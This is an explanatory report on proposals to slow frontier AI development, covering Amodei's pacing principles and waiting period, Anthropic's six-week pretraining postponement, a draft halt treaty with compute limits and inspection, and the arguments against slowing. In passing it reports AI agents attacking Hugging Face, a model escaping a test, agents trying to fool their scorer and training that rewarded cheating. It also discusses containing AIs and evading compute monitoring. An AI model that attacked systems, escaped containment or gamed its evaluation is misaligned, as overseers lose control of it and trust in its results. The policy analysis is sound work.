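| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Pretraining of the next model delayed by at least six weeks |

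The requirements would apply well before a product reaches the public. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly running on a research model that OpenAI never planned to sell, so a law covering only commercial releases would not have applied to that model.

Lifland supports the first three principles and the power to block. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still trust a government more than the companies to make those calls.

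Amodei and Lifland disagree over the fifth principle. As Johnson explains, Amodei sees two ways to control the pace of frontier AI development. The government could limit the computing power companies use for AI research, or block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it gives companies that want to move faster a reason to invest in safety. A compute limit does not, since careful and careless companies get the same allowance. Lifland prefers the limit on research compute because it does not require an official to judge whether a model is safe enough, which he thinks nobody can yet do well.

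Amodei suggests that Congress could give the deciding role to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a federal body. He also wants states to be able to pass stricter rules in most areas, and does not want compliance with the law to shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points, though he criticizes much else. The outline has some political support. Johnson notes that Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, has promised to make AI regulation a top priority for his party's new majority.

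### How a waiting period would work

Recursive self-improvement includes mundane jobs that AI companies have given models for years, such as writing code to filter data. In its extreme form, which Amodei calls "full RSI", a model would build its successor, and that model the next, without any human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks that AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should attempt it. As a middle course, he proposes a waiting period, under which companies could keep using AI in research, but only models that had existed for some time.

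A simplified example shows how this slows development. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build a new model with its current tools, and each new model doubles the speed of research. If researchers can use every model as soon as they finish it, the second takes 60 days, the third 30 and the fourth 15.

With a 60-day wait, the company finishes the first model on day 120, but researchers have to keep using their old tools until day 180. By then they have done half the work on the second model. With the first model's help they finish the other half in 30 days, on day 210. They then build the third model, also with the first model's help, which takes the full 60 days of the second model's wait. The table gives the day the company finishes each model, with the same calculation for a 14-day wait.

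| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Second | 180 | 187 | 210 |
| Third | 210 | 224 | 270 |
| Fourth | 225 | 246 | 300 |

The fourth model arrives 21 days late with the shorter wait and 75 days late with the longer one. The delay grows with each generation because each one has its own wait, but it stays well below three full waits because work continues with older models during each wait. Development still accelerates even with the 60-day wait, with the gaps between models shrinking from 90 days to 60 and then to 30. A regulator would have to keep lengthening the wait to hold the pace steady, and Amodei's proposal would let an agency increase it substantially.

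The AI Futures Project gets results of a similar size from a much more detailed model. Lifland reports that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid acceleration, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. He stresses that the uncertainty is wide. He likes the idea but wants a longer wait.

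His figures for the longer wait depend on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could try to avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps and using each new model immediately. The agency would then have to compare each new model with one from several months earlier, not only with its immediate predecessor.

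A second gap is the exemption for safety work. During Anthropic's 14-day delay, according to Parekh, staff may still use the new model for safety and security research. The exemption is sensible because staff need to study the model, but a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better research assistant. Evaluators would have to read internal logs to tell whether a team was doing only permitted work.

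Besides slowing development, even a short wait gives the company time to look for misalignment in a model before that model influences the next one. If training rewards agents for cheating, as some of OpenAI's training did, two weeks might be enough to notice the problem but probably not to correct it.

### Six weeks of delay and two or three days of effect

Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic decided the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had reached. Amodei says no incident, and no credible concern about one, prompted the decision. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

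The pause in releasing new frontier models is a separate decision, although some news reports treated the two as one. It affects models Anthropic has already trained and lasts until the company has better classifiers, which are automatic filters that detect attempts at misuse.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical employees have also moved indefinitely from building models to working on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are moving too. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's claim that it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The staff transfers may matter more than the postponement, because they take skilled people away from capability research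 for longer than six weeks.

Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that the postponement will delay the arrival of dangerous AI by a median of two to three days. The project simulates how AI research speeds up as models do more of it, and compares when capabilities arrive with and without a given policy. In this case, pretraining stops for six weeks while the rest of research and development continues.

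That last condition explains most of the gap between six weeks and three days. Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better algorithms, run smaller experiments and improve existing models through post-training. When the large run starts in January, it will benefit from whatever they have learned. The main loss is the help the new model would have given them during the delay. Suppose it would have made research 6% faster than the current model does. Getting it 42 days late then loses them 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of work. The loss would be greater if the new model were much better at research than the current one. If the postponed model itself were the first dangerous one, the danger could arrive up to six weeks later.

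Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. His group wants a full pause, so it has some reason to find a partial measure disappointing. But in the same modelling, the 14-day wait produces a delay of weeks, which suggests that the low figure reflects the type of measure rather than hostility to anything short of a pause.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His claim is about a company's position among its rivals, so it is compatible with Lifland's, which is about when dangerous capabilities arrive. The delay was also meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Six weeks of work on those problems could help a good deal even if capabilities arrive almost on schedule. Nobody has published an estimate of that benefit comparable to Lifland's figure for the delay.

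Some readers suspect that Anthropic made no real sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was now moving its computing power to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that such a public false claim would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward. METR's staff inside the company may be able to settle the matter if they can see earlier training schedules. Investors were not alarmed. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose by roughly 7% when the market opened.

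### Models that stay inside

A pause in releases does not settle what a company does with its unreleased models. Six days before Amodei's second essay, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described models far more capable than anything on sale, which staff had found difficult, and in some cases impossible, to contain or control during internal tests.

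Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can...* that staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, offer outsiders narrower products, or stop training more powerful models. Some of Mills's sources thought the problem was fixable. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, while Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back.

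Anthropic's answer is right about the danger that concerns Amodei most. A model that is never released to customers can still escape a test, as happened in July, and help build a more capable successor. Mills's account relies on anonymous sources, and outsiders cannot examine the models, so it is better evidence of how worried staff are than of how dangerous the models are. But it supports the case for rules on internal use.

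### Whether the leader should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, objects to who is making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), published five days after the first essay, he accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but says that Anthropic was winning the race and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

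Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. He writes that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose ruinous fines. An evaluator without that backing would work beside engineers who earn several times as much, and would eventually apply for a job with them. Karpf expects a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

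Amodei partly answers this in his second essay, where he now calls for a law that would require embedded evaluators at every frontier company and let the government block a model. Such a law would supply the state power that Karpf found missing, but until Congress passes one, Karpf's description still fits. In October, Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings, but it did so through a voluntary agreement.

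The charge that every proposal helps Anthropic is less convincing for the waiting period, because the company with the best model has the most to gain from using it in research immediately and so would lose the most by waiting. A general limit on the rate of progress gives more reason for suspicion, because it would tend to keep the companies in their present order.

Amodei also wants a safety-minded company in front because of what he calls the "race to the top," in which a leading company adopts a good practice, recruits and customers reward the company for it, and competitors copy it. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

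Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence, and that its rivals feel pressure to keep up in both. He considers even the best safety practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the gains in safety don't justify the added pressure to build superintelligence. Amodei admits that a company can set an example without being first, though he thinks this works less well.

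The spread of embedded evaluators is modest evidence for the race to the top. Anthropic committed to them in September, and by mid-November OpenAI had agreements too. But OpenAI was under pressure from senators, journalists and foreign governments over its agents' behaviour, and might have invited outsiders in anyway. The waiting period will be a clearer test, since no other company was under comparable pressure to adopt one when Anthropic announced it.

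Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, some because they think it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. More than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Amodei's proposed wait partly responds to them, but it would regulate the practice rather than ban it.

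### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law could make it hard for AI companies to agree to slow down, even if they all wanted to. It restricts agreements between competitors to hold back output or delay products, because such agreements usually leave customers with higher prices and less choice. A court could view a pact among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to limit the pace of new models in much the same way, whatever its purpose. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

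Altman replied that OpenAI does not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, ABC News reports. That is true of anything a company can do alone. Anthropic's delay, its 14-day wait and both companies' agreements with evaluators required no pact between rivals. Companies can also publish their safety practices for others to copy.

His reply doesn't address the problem that the July letter described. Each company is reluctant to slow down much on its own because the others might not follow, and antitrust law makes it risky for them to promise that they will. Lotz reports that on 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. Such shared limits would be hard to establish without the government.

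Congress could grant an exemption for safety agreements, but that would let the largest companies settle the terms among themselves, which is what Karpf fears. A law that set the same waiting period for every frontier company would avoid this problem, because the companies wouldn't have to make a deal with each other. But it would bind only companies subject to American law, so America's lead over China would still limit how long the wait could be.

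## Proposals to halt frontier development by treaty

Supporters of a halt think the world needs far more time than America's lead over China would allow. Their most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. The paper includes a draft treaty of 15 articles.

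Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pact between the two countries might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. They therefore want a treaty that covers every country and stops progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

### Why a short pause would not be enough

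"Nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values," Scher and colleagues write. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, not from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to say why a model made a choice or what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. Companies have not yet solved easier problems, such as stopping models from cheating on tests or preventing users from talking them out of their safeguards. With a superintelligent system, people might not survive the first serious failure, so researchers could not learn by trial and error.

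They add that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable", a figure they draw from surveys and public statements. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task. These are informed guesses that nobody can check. But the argument doesn't depend on an exact figure, because governments already take strict precautions against much smaller risks, for example in nuclear power.

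AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues think this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble. An AI weak enough to be safe may not solve the problem, and a stronger one may already be misaligned. The agents in the July incident looked for ways to fool their scorer, and a misaligned agent might likewise try to fool researchers who ask it for evidence that a model is safe.

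Scher and colleagues also want the halt to begin before anyone trains a dangerous model. Until such a model exists, inspectors need to watch only training. Afterwards they would also have to control what existing models do, wherever they run.

### The limits on training

The draft would put the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and update the rules. The council could later admit other countries. The main limits depend on how much compute a developer uses.

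| Training compute | New model | Further training of a model older than the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

Before starting, a developer seeking approval would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to agree in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Each country could therefore stop the other's medium-sized projects. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

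These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of that year. People could keep using those models but could not train new ones on that scale.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities than compute, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They set a low compute limit partly to leave room for better algorithms, which on past trends cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, the margin would soon run out. A developer training at the limit now would get roughly the capability that required 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year ago.

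### Whether a small cluster could break the limits

The draft requires countries to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold partly by working out how long an undeclared cluster would take to reach the limits on new models.

An H100 can do 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. Less precise 8-bit arithmetic doubles that speed, but a real training run achieves only about half of a chip's top speed, so the useful 8-bit rate is also about 990 trillion. Sixteen chips do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, 10²² operations would take roughly 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and 10²⁴ would take a hundred times as long, or two years.

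The owner of 16 chips could thus exceed the approval threshold in about a week, but would need two years to train a banned model from scratch. The limit on further training of older models is easier to break, because the same chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days and many older models have open weights. Somebody could break it without owning a cluster large enough to declare.

Larger clusters would break the limits much faster. The table gives Scher and colleagues' times, the dates by which they think authorities could register every cluster of each size, and the methods they consider most useful for finding one in another country.

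| Size in H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by | Ways to find one abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 | Sales records, smuggling inquiries, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 | Sales records, smuggling inquiries, whistleblowers |
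| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, smuggling inquiries, whistleblowers |

For most cluster sizes, registration comes just before an owner could finish a banned training run. The largest clusters could finish one in hours, but intelligence agencies probably already know where those are. But the schedule conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives countries 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the 16-chip threshold.

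### What inspectors could see

Verification is easiest where AI depends on scarce and bulky equipment. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on them. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count most new chips. Taiwan's disputed status complicates this, but Taiwan already admits UN nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

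Chips already in use are harder to count. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. The power lines and waste heat for a site that size show up on satellite images. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts and could sit in an ordinary office building. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, which inspectors may not be able to trace through ordinary sales records.

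Medium-sized clusters are the main weakness. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, running for a year, could do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or 30 times the limit for a new model. A model trained this way might still fall well short of superintelligence, but it would exceed anything that countries obeying the treaty could normally train.

Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. With current methods, training needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model, so limiting chips to slow cables can block large-scale training while leaving existing chatbots working. Inspectors could also use cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. If they still couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. The draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors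 at sensitive sites. This would make it more acceptable to armies and intelligence agencies, but a government that wanted to cheat might choose to do so at those sites.

### Why research is harder to control

If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, the 16-chip threshold would have to fall to about five chips after one year and two after two years to give the same protection, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Some discoveries bring much larger gains. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

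The draft treaty restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on training models across scattered sites. A division of the technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Governments would have to stop people from publishing or teaching banned work. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative.

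American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, with perhaps a few hundred critical to frontier work, so officials could follow many of them. A few people working on a different kind of AI with ordinary hardware could still escape notice.

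Governments could misuse these powers against their own citizens. Scher and colleagues accept that risk, but they think it is smaller than the risk of a few people controlling a superintelligence.

Interviews would also miss research done by AI. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence just by running, which made inspectors' work easier. They warned that checking compliance would get harder, and might become impossible, the longer countries waited. If Amodei is right that AI has greatly sped up AI research since the summer of 2026, inspectors' work is no longer as easy. A treaty signed now would have to control what people ask existing models to do, including the stronger models that companies keep for internal use. If inspectors could not check this, owners would have to switch off clusters that serve ordinary customers.

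### Violations and withdrawal

A member that suspected cheating could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours and could face up to 20 of these inspections a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. Each would then have to rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to monitor the other. Members would promise to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

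If diplomacy and sanctions failed, any member could take "protective actions" against a country trying to build superintelligence, even one that had never joined the treaty. These would include sabotaging its computers and bombing its data centres. The other members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite two precedents: Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in 2025.

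Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas an attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war. A threat to attack is therefore least believable against the two countries most able to break the limits. The risk of nuclear war also weakens the argument for a treaty based on a 10% chance of extinction, because supporters have to show that the treaty would remove more risk than enforcing it would add.

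A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up or disable its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. A country leaving to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to refuse, and with 100,000 chips it could exceed the training limit in an afternoon. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, but did not include them in the draft.

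### Plan A and Plan B

A rival proposal would slow development rather than stop it for decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that the economy could still double every year under the plan.

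Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the scenario, describes how the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them into licensed data centres that each side could audit. The planners estimate that 98.5% of existing chips could be found and that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.

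From the early 2030s, companies would train stronger models under a capability limit that both countries raised together. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AIs were about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use those AIs for alignment research.

Scher and colleagues call this method a gamble. The planners' answer is to contain the working AIs. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything they did, and the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that a model would need decades to copy itself out. These precautions go well beyond those in OpenAI's July test, but they would still depend on people acting on warnings, which OpenAI's staff failed to do.

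If a country had the equivalent of two million H100s, the 1.5% that inspectors failed to find would be 30,000 chips, enough to pass Scher and colleagues' 10²⁴ limit in about nine hours. But that limit is far below what superintelligence is likely to need. The planners calculate that a secret project with this share of a country's compute would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very quickly. A major discovery in algorithms could shorten that time.

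Commenters on the scenario disagreed about how to prevent such a discovery. One wanted to penalise researchers who share new methods, because an algorithm that needed little enough computing power would make data-centre inspections useless. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting speech could make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe. Another commenter pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, either could run it in secret.

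The AI Futures Project also offers a longer halt, called Plan S, and Lifland links to Scher and colleagues' draft for it. One of the scenario's authors says Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

Plan B is the fallback if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race whatever happens. As Lifland describes it, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while using other means to slow Chinese projects. The pace would then depend again on the American lead, which a treaty was supposed to avoid.

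### Whether a halt would end in a jump

A halt might postpone the danger and make it more sudden. If factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods while training is on hold, the first company to train a model afterwards can use all of those gains at once. If training efficiency continues to triple each year, three years of new methods would let a developer get as much from one FLOP as from 27 today. Without a halt, the same progress would come through a series of models, and developers could study each before building the next.

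Scher and colleagues' draft tries to stop this build-up by restricting research into better algorithms and chips and letting the Executive Council cap the number of chips made each year. They suggest lifting the restrictions only after alignment researchers have had years of success, and then building advanced AI in a project under global monitoring. If all of that held, the race would not resume when the restrictions ended.

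If the treaty collapsed early, the existing chips would still exist and countries could resume training immediately. Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of the chips and closing the factories that make them, which could force a country to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided against it because people would lose the AI services they already use.

Plan A avoids a very long halt mainly because the deal might collapse. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START and New START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If AI capabilities rise gradually under the deal, they would jump less if it failed. Enforcement may also get easier. A review of the scenario, *Plan A by AI 2040*, predicts that AI will help little with enforcement at first but much more later.

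Plan A also creates a build-up, however, because it adds computing power while holding back algorithms. An unexpected algorithmic breakthrough would then have far more hardware to run on. A contributor to the project prefers the opposite approach, with tight limits on chips and slower but continuing work on algorithms, and thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself.

The choice between these plans depends heavily on how long a treaty between the United States and China would last. If it could last for many decades, a full halt would give researchers more time to work on alignment and reduce the need to trust powerful AI to do that work. If it would probably fail within ten or twenty years, the case for Plan A is stronger, because it is meant to make progress on alignment before then.

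### Public support and first steps

In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China.

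CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published in September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That position is closer to pacing or Plan A than to a decades-long halt. But someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could still object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

In *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, the Team Human campaign asks people to sign a statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The campaign's leaders are online video creators, including Mark Rober and Kurzgesagt, with more than 300 million subscribers in total. The Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Like the 2025 statement on superintelligence, the Team Human statement sets no compute limit and proposes no way to check compliance. Supporters of pacing, Plan A and a full halt can all sign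 it, so lawmakers will not be able to tell from it which of these the signatories want.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for the proposed treaty, so they sketch a gradual route to it. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration that included a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. They would then set up secure lines between senior officials, tell each other in advance about major training runs, and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems. They would negotiate binding limits only after taking these steps.

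These early steps require much less trust than foreign inspections and would be useful even if no halt followed. Each government could check the other's notices against its own intelligence and judge how reliable they are before agreeing to anything more demanding.

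## The case against slowing, and the White House accord

The American government does not want a treaty or a slower pace of AI development. On 23 September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that concern about controlling AI was "not a reason to pause its further development", and he opposed any new international structure to restrain it. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, also quote him as wanting allies and partners to share in the benefits. Trump had said the day before that the United States would reject efforts to control AI.

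Kratsios held this view well before the July incident. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said at a summit in New Delhi in February. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports his reason, that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". In his summit speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried a year earlier to turn the discussion "from safety to opportunity".

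People can object to pausing without objecting to global governance, and vice versa. Amodei's waiting period, for example, would not stop any training and could work through American law alone. Most of the arguments below are about the slowdown itself, and many of the people who make them have no connection to the administration.

### Cures that would come later

Amodei gave one of the best-known accounts of what people could lose through a delay. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he suggested that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. If he is right, slowing down means some people will die of diseases that AI would have helped cure.

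In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to publicise the dangers of AI, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence ended ageing, and people died only at the rate that healthy young adults do now, they could expect to live about another 1,400 years. If the attempt has a probability *p* of killing everyone, it offers an average of (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *p* is below about 97%.

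That calculation compares building superintelligence with never building it, but hardly anyone who wants a slowdown proposes never building it. About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from its first day, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would mean 62 million preventable deaths. In a world of 8.2 billion people, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about three quarters of a percentage point.

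The disagreement is mostly about how much safer a year's delay would make AI, which nobody has measured. Bostrom's fuller models account for safety research. Under many assumptions, the best course in these models is to move quickly to the brink of superintelligence and then pause briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He deliberately counts only people alive now, and anyone who also gives weight to future generations has reason to accept a much longer delay.

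### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI will transform the world so suddenly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products that use those methods, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Methods can improve quickly while adoption stays slow. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to produce a clear gain in productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

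Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two thirds of cases when researchers checked it in hospital use. Experiences like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect society to have decades to adapt. They want governments to focus on resilience, which means limiting the damage from failures and recovering from them, instead of restricting who can build powerful models.

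They also argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis and should not guide policy. This is a serious objection to Scher and colleagues' treaty, which its supporters justify partly by citing a 10% chance of extinction. It weakens Amodei's case less, because he relies partly on an attack that happened, though his botnet warning is also a forecast.

The essay came out before the advances of 2026 but is consistent with them, because Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed for methods improving faster than people adopt them. The July incident is harder to reconcile with their argument, because most of the agents ran on a research model that had no customers, and slow adoption does not protect against damage a model can do before anyone adopts it.

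They would presumably call for better control. They point to methods engineers already use in computer security, such as giving a program only the access it needs, monitoring what it does and building in ways to cut it off. OpenAI's usual precautions made attacks far rarer when it reran the July test, which supports their view. But controls only help if companies keep them on and act on warnings, which OpenAI did not do before the attack.

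If adoption is slow, however, the argument that slowing development would delay cures becomes weaker. A hospital that needs ten years to make good use of today's models loses little if the next one arrives a year late. It is difficult for an opponent of slowing to maintain both that AI will cure diseases very soon and that it will spread slowly enough to be safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to monitor how people use AI and how it fails, because better evidence would reduce uncertainty. An incident reporting system would therefore suit them as well as it suits people who want to slow frontier AI development.

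### How much of a lead there is to lose

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, describes AI development as an economic and ideological race with China. On this view, an American slowdown would leave the dangers of AI in place and give China control over them.

The lead is short by most estimates, including Amodei's (rarely more than 6 to 12 months) and Scher and colleagues' (about six months). In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. These estimates depend mainly on models that outsiders can test. The lead may be longer if American companies are holding back much stronger models, as their employees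 told Mills, but Chinese companies may be holding models back too.

With a seven-month lead, the United States can delay its AI development by a total of seven months before China catches up, whether it stops or only slows down. If American companies stopped completely and Chinese companies continued at their current speed, China would catch up in seven months. If American companies worked at half speed, it would take 14 months, and at three-quarters speed, 28. In each case, American AI would by then be seven months behind where it would otherwise have been.

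This assumes that Chinese companies would progress just as fast without new American models to learn from, which is doubtful. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers, collected in more than 16 million exchanges. If that is a large part of how Chinese companies keep up, slower American releases would slow them down too. Anthropic has campaigned for tighter controls on China, so it has an interest in making this dependence look large.

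Competition with China is a much better argument against the United States slowing AI development alone than against both countries slowing together. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China is not opposed to international oversight of AI within a UN framework. Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that the two countries had discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Discussing incidents is far less than agreeing to limit the pace of development, but it shows that competition does not rule out all cooperation.

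### Who would gain power

Many opponents suspect that safety rules would mainly protect leading companies. In his Paris speech of February 2025, Vance advised governments to be wary when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation and to consider whom the rules would benefit. That November, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that people seeking regulatory capture were "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

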